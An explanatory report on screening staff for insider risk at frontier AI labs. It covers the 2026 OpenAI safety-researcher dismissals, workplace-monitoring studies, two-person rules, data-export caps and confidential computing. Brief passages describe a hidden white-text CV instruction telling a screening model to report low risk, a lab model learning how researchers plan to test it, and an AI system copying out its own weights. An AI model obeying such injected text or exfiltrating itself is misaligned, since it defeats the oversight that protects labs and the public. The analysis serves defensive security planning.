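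The prosecutions frightened many people who had not been charged. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), a study of Chinese-origin scientists in the United States, found that some were considering leaving the country or avoiding federal grants. Far fewer may have left. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 leading Chinese-origin AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had left for Chinese ones.

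That is good evidence against a mass departure, but it covers only people who had already settled in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang also see signs that more top researchers now stay in China from the start. Losing even a few people can matter. One of the ten who left, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

Suspecting the wrong person can also protect the real culprit. In the late 1990s the FBI was looking for a spy and wrongly suspected Brian Kelley, a CIA officer. The CIA suspended him for about 18 months. The spy was Robert Hanssen of the FBI, who remained free until 2001.

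AI tools may add biases of their own, and studies have found these in opposite directions. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) put different names on more than 500 CVs and had three language models match them to jobs. The models preferred names typical of white people in 85% of tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave newer models more realistic hiring instructions and found that they preferred Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Neither team tested Chinese names or security screening, so a lab would have to test its own tool, for instance by running the same file under several names and comparing the ratings.

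Supporters of screening reply that vetting individuals is fairer than the likely alternative. According to Just Security, American officials had considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, until companies objected. A lab that can show it vets people carefully has a better argument against such a ban. The supporters' reply is persuasive only if reviewers judge people by their actions, because adding up their contacts could come close to a ban by nationality.

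### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A tool that searches for signs that someone is preparing to steal from a lab will also find people who are about to talk to a journalist, a regulator or a union. Both groups may read widely in internal documents, contact outsiders and resent management.

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. A month earlier The Information had published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly makes its reasoning less visible to people, and OpenAI had looked for the source. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which retells a Wall Street Journal report, security staff called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an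 encrypted messaging app. The security staff reportedly found disappearing messages exchanged with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher.

OpenAI says the three fired employees mishandled sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

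The three deny leaking anything, and each describes a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, while it investigated how OpenAI's AI agents had hacked the software company Hugging Face. He says OpenAI told him, without details and only verbally, that the problem was how he communicated with METR.
- Balesni worked on the same investigation and on an effort to get several companies to keep their models' reasoning visible. He says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety groups.
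- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the article about Astra undermined their own work, so they had no reason to leak it.

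Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, and disappearing messages would leave little to publish. Using them is also a weak sign of guilt, because anyone who values privacy would want them as much as a leaker would. None of these accounts mentions AI in the investigation. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* says it is unclear whether OpenAI has ever caught anyone with its reported leak-hunting version of ChatGPT.

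The case shows how closely a safety researcher's work can resemble leaking. Korbak's job included discussing a sensitive incident with outsiders, so software that ranked staff by their contact with outside organisations would probably have put him near the top.

Korbak and colleagues say the dismissals have made their former coworkers afraid to speak. That is plausible, but they no longer worked at OpenAI when they said it, and they had a stake in the matter. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. It hasn't done so, and in November it announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

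Frightened staff may also keep quiet about security problems. Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI about the dismissals on 29 October. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they said two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models months before the Hugging Face hack. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2024 over alleged leaks, had earlier told the board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign theft. A tool that looked for resentment towards management might have flagged all three, although they were trying to make the company more secure.

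Those who favour screening can reply that good motives don't make a leak harmless. A foreign intelligence service might hack the phone of the well-meaning outsider who received it, and a lab that never investigated leaks would soon have no secrets. These risks justify looking for the source of a specific leak, but not giving everyone a score for discontent.

### Separating whistleblowing from theft

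The clearest difference between a whistleblower and a thief is what they take. A whistleblower can report a dangerous model with a test result, an email or their own account of a meeting, without sending anyone the weights. A lab can therefore treat any unapproved transfer of weights as a possible theft, whatever the person's motive, and apply different rules to documents and conversations.

| What the monitor records | What the lab should do |
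|---|---|
| A large transfer from weight storage to an unapproved place | Block it and investigate |
| A design document sent to a personal account | Investigate, but have an independent lawyer check for a protected report before anyone reads private messages |
| Contact with a regulator, a lawyer or a union | Leave it out of the score and don't read it |
| Contact with an outside evaluator | Compare it with written rules on what staff may share |
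| Complaints about safety, security or pay | Leave them out of the score |

The second row is the hardest, because a whistleblower may copy documents as proof and a thief may claim to be a whistleblower. The lawyer could compare what the person copied with what they say they wanted to report. For example, an engineer who says she wanted to report a failed safety test would have trouble explaining why she also copied chip designs.

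The measure in the fourth row works only if the rules exist. Korbak and colleagues say OpenAI was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and they ask the company to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. Clear rules would also help the security team, which could then point to the rule someone had broken.

A thief could abuse the third row by sending files to a complicit lawyer. The lab can reduce this risk by capping the size of transfers to protected recipients, so that a few hundred pages can go through but hundreds of gigabytes can't.

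### Does monitoring make staff behave worse?

Monitoring slightly increases stress, on average. Ravid, White and colleagues (2022) pooled 94 samples, totaling 23,461 people, in a meta-analysis of electronic monitoring at work. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress and −0.01, practically zero, with job performance. If half of a workforce were monitored and stress followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.11 would mean the average monitored worker was more stressed than about 59% of unmonitored workers, compared with 50% if monitoring had no effect.

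Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) pooled 70 samples, many of them presumably from the same studies, and got the same figure for stress. They also found a correlation of 0.09 between monitoring and harmful behaviour at work. Some of this correlation may exist because employers have more reason to monitor workplaces where people already break rules.

Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that those who were monitored admitted to more rule-breaking, including theft of office equipment. To test whether monitoring was the cause, they then gave about 200 people a set of tasks with a chance to cheat. The half who were told they were under electronic surveillance cheated more. The researchers' explanation is that people under surveillance feel less responsible for their own conduct. The effect was weaker among people who thought they were being treated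 fairly.

Cheating on a researcher's task is very different from stealing a frontier model, and one study of real theft suggests the opposite, that monitoring reduces theft. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by waiting staff. Recorded theft fell by about a fifth and revenue rose by about 7%, mostly because existing staff changed their behaviour.

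These findings may differ because the monitoring had different purposes. The restaurant software searched sales records for particular tricks, such as cancelling a bill after the customer had paid in cash, whereas most of the monitoring in the meta-analyses was meant to measure how well people worked. Ravid and colleagues found that staff had better attitudes when monitoring was less invasive and employers were open about it. A lab that tells engineers it tracks every copy of the weights is therefore likely to cause less resentment than one that secretly scores their moods, though nobody has tested this at a frontier lab. The average effects are also small enough that stress alone isn't a strong argument against monitoring access to weights.

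### A file that helps foreign recruiters

A lab's screening files would save a foreign intelligence service from having to collect the same information one person at a time.

In a hack that the US government disclosed in 2015, thieves took background-investigation records on 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that then ran most clearance investigations. About 1.8 million of those people had never applied for a clearance and were mostly applicants' spouses or partners. The files included completed clearance questionnaires, and the thieves also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints. American officials suspected China of the hack.

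It is hard to show how much the theft helped foreign recruiters, because successful recruitments stay secret. But the loss is permanent, because officers can't change their fingerprints or family ties abroad the way a bank can replace a stolen card number.

A lab's file would be far smaller but more concentrated, and it might be stored in ordinary office software. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, describes a test in which the security company Cathedral attacked third-party software that Anthropic uses for personnel, customer records and IT. In under 12 hours, Cathedral's AI agent reached employees' pay, job offers, meeting notes and messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic said the test involved a limited number of systems and didn't reach weights or code. Even so, a lab that kept its screening files in similar software would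 have exposed them.

Supporters of vetting can point out that spies already learn a great deal from LinkedIn, data brokers and stolen credit records, including an engineer's employer and perhaps her debts. But those sources are less likely to reveal what she told an interviewer in confidence about a relative's arrest or her own depression.

### Vendors, models and the people who run them

Whoever runs the screening also gains access to the results. In the 2015 theft, the hackers used a login stolen from a contractor that carried out background investigations. Another contractor, USIS, had vetted Edward Snowden. The Justice Department accused it of submitting at least 665,000 investigations to the government without finishing its own quality reviews. USIS later gave up at least $30 million in payments to settle the case. A lab that buys screening has to trust the vendor both to do the work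 and to protect the results.

AI adds new ways to tamper with the screening process. An applicant could hide an instruction in a CV, in white text on a white page, telling the model to report a low risk. Someone at the vendor could change the model's settings so that a particular person always passed or a rival always failed. If an agent can search every employee's messages, its account is also an attractive target for theft.

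A lab that uses its own model to search safety researchers' messages may also show the model how they plan to test it or its successor. Anthropic's advertisement for an internal risk investigator asks for someone who can use Claude to speed up inquiries, according to Huxiu. A lab could exclude those researchers' channels from the search or use another company's model, though the second option would share the messages with that company.

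### Who screens executives and the security team?

Executives can approve exceptions to access rules, and the security team can see who is under suspicion, so both are good targets for recruitment. Hanssen worked in counterintelligence and searched the FBI's case files for his own name to check whether anyone was investigating him.

Anthropic is recruiting for 33 insider-risk roles in 2026, up from 14 in 2025, and OpenAI for 22, up from nine, according to figures from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs cited by Huxiu. Each new investigator may need access to logs, messages and personal files across the company.

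Executives may face less scrutiny than the engineers below them. A recruiter of security staff told Huxiu's source that security teams have no veto and that executives do what they want. A former head of security at ASML, the Dutch chip-equipment maker, guessed from experience that 90% of companies ignore the risk of someone infiltrating their leadership. A security chief who finds undisclosed foreign payments to the chief executive has to report them to someone the chief executive can't dismiss.

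An outside firm that reports to the board could screen executives and the security team, under the same rules that apply to everyone else with similar access. A lab could also require two investigators from different teams to open anyone's file together, and keep the record of each search where neither can edit it. These precautions wouldn't stop two investigators who were colluding, but they would have made Hanssen's searches for his own name much riskier.

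### Safeguards for each harm

| Harm | Main safeguard | How it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful exclusion | Appeal | Someone who took no part in the first decision reviews it; the person keeps their pay and does other work meanwhile |
| Suppressed dissent | Separation from management | Managers can't order a search of someone's messages; an independent lawyer approves each one |
| Damaged trust | Notice and narrow limits | Staff know what the lab tracks, and the tracking centres on the weights |
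| Theft of the files | Deletion | The lab keeps the decision and its reasons, and deletes raw records when the law allows |
| Abuse by vendors or security staff | Outside audit | An auditor checks searches, decisions and the software |

Appeals would correct mistakes, as they did for some applicants refused access to dangerous pathogens. But an appeal does little for someone who can't see the evidence, and a lab may have good reasons to hide a counterintelligence source. British courts deal with a similar problem by appointing a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who sees the secret evidence and argues for the person affected. A lab could hire someone for the same role. The advocate couldn't discuss the secret evidence with the person being screened, but could notice, for example, that it concerned someone else with the same name.

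Keeping search approval separate from management matters most when the suspect has criticised a manager. The approver should ask what the lab thinks has leaked, why this employee could have leaked it and whether a narrower search would be enough. The approver would then reject a request to read six months of someone's messages because they seem disloyal, but would probably approve a request to check who opened one design document in the week before an article appeared.

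Deleting records conflicts with some of the other safeguards. An appeal requires records, a slow theft may show up only in old logs, and California requires employers to keep records of automated employment decisions for four years. A lab can still delete a credit report that it no longer needs for any of these purposes. It can encrypt the remaining records and store them separately from the personnel system, so that a breach of that system doesn't expose information about everyone's relatives and debts.

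An outside auditor could rerun the screening software on old files with the names changed and compare how often it flags staff from different countries. The auditor could also pick 50 searches of employees' messages at random and check that each had a specific reason and an approval. The results should go to the board as well as management, because an executive who ordered an improper search might otherwise be the only person to read about it.

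## Could screening stop model weights from being stolen?

Safeguards like these take time and money, and they are worth having only if the screening prevents enough theft. Many ways of stealing weights don't involve a disloyal employee, so even perfect screening wouldn't prevent them.

### Which thefts need an insider?

RAND lists 38 ways an attacker could reach a lab's weights and groups them by type of attack, such as stealing passwords or compromising suppliers. The table sorts the same 38 by the help an attacker needs from inside the lab.

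| Help needed from inside | Routes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A willing or coerced insider | 5 | Bribery, extortion, a planted applicant, pressure on the organisation, access that the organisation approved |
| An unwitting insider | 8 | A tricked employee, an exposed password, a forgotten copy of the weights, out-of-date software |
| None | 25 | Unknown software flaws, compromised suppliers, eavesdropping, an armed break-in |

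Some routes could go in more than one row. For example, a thief might get past a locked door by copying a key or by following an employee who holds it open, and a supplier's technician might take a bribe.

Screening for loyalty addresses the case in the first row but does little about the second, where the employee means no harm. For example, a breach at LastPass, the password manager company, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years.

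The five routes make up 13% of the 38, but that figure doesn't measure their share of the risk, because it counts every route equally. Theft by a bribed researcher, for example, is presumably more likely than theft by an invading army. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant danger and could also help with many of the other routes. They disagreed widely about how feasible bribery, extortion and planting applicants are.

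The count is still a useful warning. RAND points out that strong protection against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another. Even if all its staff were loyal, a lab would still have 33 routes to guard.

### How secure are the labs now?

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a December 2026 Financial Times report on security reviews of the two companies. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, which is enough to stop criminal gangs but not a capable state. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

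Other accounts differ slightly. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, says the same reviews placed both companies below level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls security at frontier labs generally "broadly equivalent" to level 3.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the precise rating, since an outsider can miss both strengths and weaknesses. But Anthropic concedes much of RAND's point in its own August 2026 risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on that report, explains that the company's protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state hackers who use chains of previously unknown flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier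 developer is currently secure against those attackers.

"Sophisticated" may cover more people than it seems to. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy used the word for any insider who had access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access. If the August report uses the same definition, Anthropic doesn't promise to stop an ordinary researcher with everyday access and a simple plan. RAND's third level is supposed to cover disgruntled employees, so Rosen's "not even fully" looks reasonable, at least for Anthropic.

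The risk report lists ten controls that protect the weights, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, a list of approved programs, and hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts. Nine restrict what people, devices or software can do, the tenth monitors for unusual activity, and none assesses anyone's character. Outsiders can't judge how well the controls work, because Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them and didn't identify which.

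### Fewer people with access

Suppose that one person in 1,000 would steal the weights, and that each person's loyalty is independent of everyone else's. The table shows the chance that a group contains at least one person who would steal them.

| People who can copy the weights | Without screening | If screening removes half of the thieves |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 10% |
| 20 | 2% | 1% |

Cutting the number of people with access from 200 to 20 reduces the risk of theft far more than screening all 200. Screening alone would have to remove about nine thieves in ten to achieve the same result, and nobody has shown that any tool can do that. The benefit of the cut would be smaller than the table shows, because a foreign recruiter would concentrate on the 20 who remained. The cut could also slow research somewhat, though RAND thinks restricted interfaces can reduce the slowdown considerably.

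An incident at Anthropic shows how this kind of separation helps when vetting is weak. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform in April 2026 and obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, and they never reached any weights. Around 50,000 people did such work for Anthropic's vendors, and only the vendors had vetted them. Vetting them all more thoroughly would have been a slow and expensive way to protect weights that they had no reason to access.

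### Two people instead of one

Under a two-person rule, a thief needs an accomplice. If one person in 1,000 is disloyal and each person's loyalty is independent of the other's, the chance that both are disloyal is one in a million (0.001 × 0.001).

Two engineers' disloyalty may not be independent. Suppose one engineer has already been recruited and knows her colleagues well enough to pick one with a 10% chance of agreeing to help. The chance of a disloyal pair is then 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. That is 100 times higher than if their disloyalty were independent, but still ten times lower than the risk from one person acting alone. The recruiter also takes a bigger risk, because nine in ten colleagues approached this way would refuse and some of them would report it.

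A thief shouldn't be able to choose who approves her request. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce American government guidance that suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. If the thief and one accomplice belong to a group of 20, a randomly chosen approver would be the accomplice one time in 19. But the thief could keep making legitimate requests until the accomplice was chosen, with about an even chance of this happening within 13 requests (1 − (18/19)^13). The lab should therefore draw a new approver for each copy, and treat withdrawing a request after seeing who will review it as a warning sign.

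Software can enforce the two-person rule. In one method the draft SL5 standard suggests, each person holds part of a cryptographic secret, and the system can't unlock the weights without both parts. This doesn't help if the second person can't judge what they are approving, as happened with many of Microsoft's "digital escorts".

Screening and the two-person rule strengthen each other, but the rule contributes more. If one in 1,000 people is disloyal, the chance that two independent people are both disloyal is one in a million, so the rule improves the odds a thousandfold without any screening. Screening that halves the share of disloyal people to one in 2,000 cuts that chance by a further three quarters, to one in four million.

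ICANN, the private nonprofit that coordinates the internet's naming system, already requires several people to act together to use its root signing key, which computers use to check that the answers they get about internet addresses are genuine. The key is kept inside tamper-resistant hardware at two sites, in California and Virginia. For each site, seven volunteers from the internet community hold keys to safe-deposit boxes containing the smartcards that activate the hardware. At least three of the seven must take part, alongside ICANN staff. They normally meet about four times a year, follow a published script and broadcast the whole ceremony.

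ICANN cares who these volunteers are, but it doesn't have to judge every one of them correctly. If one person in 1,000 were disloyal, the chance that at least three of seven independent volunteers were disloyal would be about one in 29 million. The arrangement can be inconvenient. In February 2020, ICANN postponed a ceremony because a safe wouldn't open.

A lab can't copy the root key ceremony exactly, because the root key is tiny and its keepers need it for only a few hours a year, whereas thousands of chips use a model's weights every second. A lab could still hold ceremonies for rare operations, such as moving a model to a new data centre or changing who can approve copies, but it would need something faster for daily research.

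### Limits on outgoing data

A frontier model is large, so a lab can slow theft by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold it. Copying out a two-terabyte model takes under two days at 12.5 megabytes a second, roughly the speed of a home broadband connection, and about 23 days at one megabyte a second.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full model (2 terabytes) | Compressed copy (500 gigabytes) |
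|---|---|---|
| 12.5 megabytes a second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 6 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 6 years | 19 months |

These times assume that the thief uses the whole connection, which other users would notice. Someone who took only a tenth of it, to hide among ordinary traffic, would need 231 days to remove the full model at one megabyte a second. The limit only has to give the lab enough time to notice the theft, so it works best with a running total of the data sent to each destination.

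The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful and thought it would barely affect legitimate work, while others called it ineffective and said it would severely harm legitimate use. They may have had different systems in mind. One megabyte a second carries about 170,000 words of English text, which is plenty for a research team reading a model's answers. A public service is harder to restrict. If a billion people each received 1,000 words a day, the answers alone would take about 70 megabytes a second, and at that speed a thief could copy out the whole model in eight hours. Dividing the service among 100 data centres with separate limits would help against a thief in one of them, but someone who controlled them all could take a different part of the model from each.

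Moving weights between sites is another problem. In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues require each isolated zone that holds weights to fit inside one building, with a physical cap on its outgoing connection. Anything too big for the cap has to travel on encrypted disks. They acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant data centres. It also makes transfers depend on people again, because somebody has to carry the disks. The standard's *Open Questions* include how low the caps should be.

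Data limits would also slow down an AI system that tried to copy out its own weights. Thiergart and colleagues treat such an attempt as a distinct kind of insider threat, and no background check could prevent it.

### Chips that never expose the weights

The most ambitious protection is a stronger form of confidential computing, which would let people use a model without being able to read its weights. In the design Thiergart and colleagues want, the weights reach the AI chip encrypted. The chip first proves, with a digital signature, that it is genuine and running approved firmware. It then decrypts the weights internally and re-encrypts any data before the surrounding computer can export it. The lab would then have less reason to screen that computer's administrators for warning signs such as debt.

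Labs can't yet buy hardware that fully protects model weights from the people who work with them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely for part of their protection on a secure area in the separate, ordinary processor next to the AI chip. Current chips also can't stop someone from combining several permitted operations into a forbidden one. A researcher who is allowed to multiply a layer of the model by any list of numbers and see the result can recover that layer's weights one column at a time. Thiergart and colleagues propose allowing only operations that the lab has checked both separately and in combination, which would take a lot of engineering.

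RAND found overwhelming agreement in 2024 that confidential computing was the right next step. But chip makers need years to add new security features. Researchers would also have to change how they work, because the draft standard bans interactive coding in the zones that hold weights and requires the lab to test and sign all code before it runs there.

### How much would screening lower the total risk?

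Nobody has measured this, but a simple estimate shows which assumptions matter. Suppose 30% of the risk of theft comes from attacks that need a willing insider, and screening prevents half of those. The total risk then falls by 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. If some of the attackers whom screening stops go on to steal the weights another way, the benefit shrinks:

reduction in total risk = share needing a willing insider × share of those thefts prevented × (1 − share that happen anyway by another route)

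| Share of risk that needs a willing insider | Share of those thefts that screening prevents | Fall in total risk if nobody switches routes | Fall if half switch and succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 2% | 1% |
| 30% | 20% | 6% | 3% |
| 30% | 50% | 15% | 7.5% |
| 60% | 20% | 12% | 6% |
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 15% |

Assuming that character tests would prevent half of insider thefts is generous. In the earlier example, rejecting the 10% of applicants with the lowest integrity scores kept out only 16% of future thieves. A lab might prevent more thefts by combining identity checks, declarations and tracking of the weights, but some of that improvement would come from the tracking rather than the screening.

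How many attackers switch to hacking depends on who they are. An engineer who wants to take a model to her own startup probably has no team of hackers, so refusing her access may well prevent the theft. An intelligence service does have hackers, and while labs remain around level 3, it can try to break in over the network if it fails to recruit an employee. Screening today would therefore do more to stop opportunists than to stop the attackers who worry governments most.

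According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company similarly expects weight theft to become more attractive as it closes other ways of getting its models' abilities, such as training a rival model on their answers.

Technical protections can lower the total risk more than screening, even if they stop a smaller share of the thefts they apply to, because they apply to more thefts. If insiders carried out 30% of thefts, screening that stopped half of those would lower the total risk by 15%, while data limits that stopped a quarter of all thefts would lower it by 25%.

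But the order in which a lab adds protections changes how much screening helps. Suppose willing insiders account for 30 of 100 units of risk, and everything else accounts for 70. Technical protections then remove 80% of the other risk but only half of the insider risk, because insiders know the system and have legitimate reasons to use it.

| | Before technical protections | After |
|---|---|---|
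| Risk from willing insiders | 30 | 15 |
| All other risk | 70 | 14 |
| Share that needs a willing insider | 30% | 52% |
| Units removed if screening halves the insider risk | 15 | 7.5 |
| Fall in the risk that remained | 15% | 26% |

Screening removes less risk at the better-protected lab, but it matters more there compared with the lab's other next steps. Attackers would also find it harder to switch to another route. This is the best argument for the deep vetting in the draft SL5 standard, which is meant for labs that have already closed most of the easier routes. It assumes that technical protections are weaker against insiders than against outsiders. If a two-person rule and secure chips cut insider and outsider risk by 90% each, insiders would still account for only 30% of the remaining risk.

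### Where screening still counts

The case for screening is clearest with planted applicants. Technical limits can stop a planted applicant from copying the weights, but they won't prevent the lab from hiring that person and letting them learn how its defences work. Anthropic has already had applicants with false identities, and identity checks cost little.

Every technical limit also has someone who can change it. An engineer may be able to raise the cap on outgoing data, sign new code for the protected machines, or add a name to the list of approvers. An executive may be able to order any of these in an emergency. A lab can require two people for such changes, but it still has to trust a small group. Those people deserve more scrutiny than a researcher who can only query the model. From its fourth security level upwards, RAND recommends extending vetting beyond staff to investors and others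 in positions of influence.

Data limits do almost nothing to protect secrets that people can remember. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how a lab might protect the techniques behind its models. These techniques are valuable because better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. An engineer can explain one of them in conversation, and a 20-page description of 60 kilobytes would leave in six seconds at a limit of ten kilobytes a second.

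Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to obtain such secrets. The people they consulted rated human-intelligence threats as highly feasible for every kind of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. In the estimate above, the share of risk that depends on people is probably higher for ideas than for weights, so screening could address more of the risk.

Much of that risk comes from carelessness, though. Staff accidentally give away secrets in casual conversation and conference talks, and loyal employees can do this as easily as disloyal ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartmentalisation their central measure, so that each person learns only the parts of a project they need. They introduce formal insider-threat programmes at their third level of protection, and vetting to government standards only at the fourth and fifth, where labs might also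 have to restrict researchers' travel and communication. A lab that did all this might lose more from slower research than it gained by keeping its secrets.

### Which steps should come first?

The table ranks screening steps, including activity monitoring, by likely benefit relative to cost. The order is a judgement, because nobody has compared these steps at a frontier lab.

| Step | Whom it covers | Likely benefit | Cost |
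|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Track every transfer of weights | Everyone with access, and any stolen logins | High, because it can catch a theft under way | Moderate, mostly engineering |
| 2. Confirm identity in person, and check later that the same person is doing the work | Staff and contractors in sensitive jobs | High against false identities, none against other thieves | Low |
| 3. Require declarations of outside jobs, companies and foreign payments, and check them | People who can reach the weights or major secrets | Moderate, because a false answer is a clear reason to withdraw access | Low |
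| 4. Interview the person and referees, and review finances where the law allows | The few dozen who can copy weights or change the limits | Moderate, and higher at a well-protected lab | Moderate, and intrusive |
| 5. Repeat record checks | The same few dozen | Low to moderate, because private offers and threats leave no record | Low in money, with legal conditions that vary by country |
| 6. Look for unusual access to documents | Staff who handle valuable research | Moderate for ideas, low for people stealing their own work | High, because of false alarms |
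| 7. Give integrity questionnaires | Applicants | Low | Low in money, but the lab rejects good applicants |
| 8. Infer loyalty from mood, personality or signs of lying | Anyone | Unproven, probably very low | High, because of legal risk, false accusations and lost trust |

Deep vetting comes fourth because it is harder to evaluate than the steps above it, not because it would be expensive. At 40 hours per person, interviews and checks for 30 people would occupy one investigator for about seven months. That cost is trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, so the vetting could be worthwhile even if it only slightly lowered the chance of theft. Vetting 5,000 people the same way would take 200,000 hours, most of it spent on people who can't reach the weights.

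If an intelligence agency agreed to check those 30 names against its files, that check would belong near the top of the list, since it could reveal a planted agent with a clean public record. For now, a lab with weights on researchers' laptops and no limit on outgoing data would gain more from fixing those problems than from any of steps 3 to 8.
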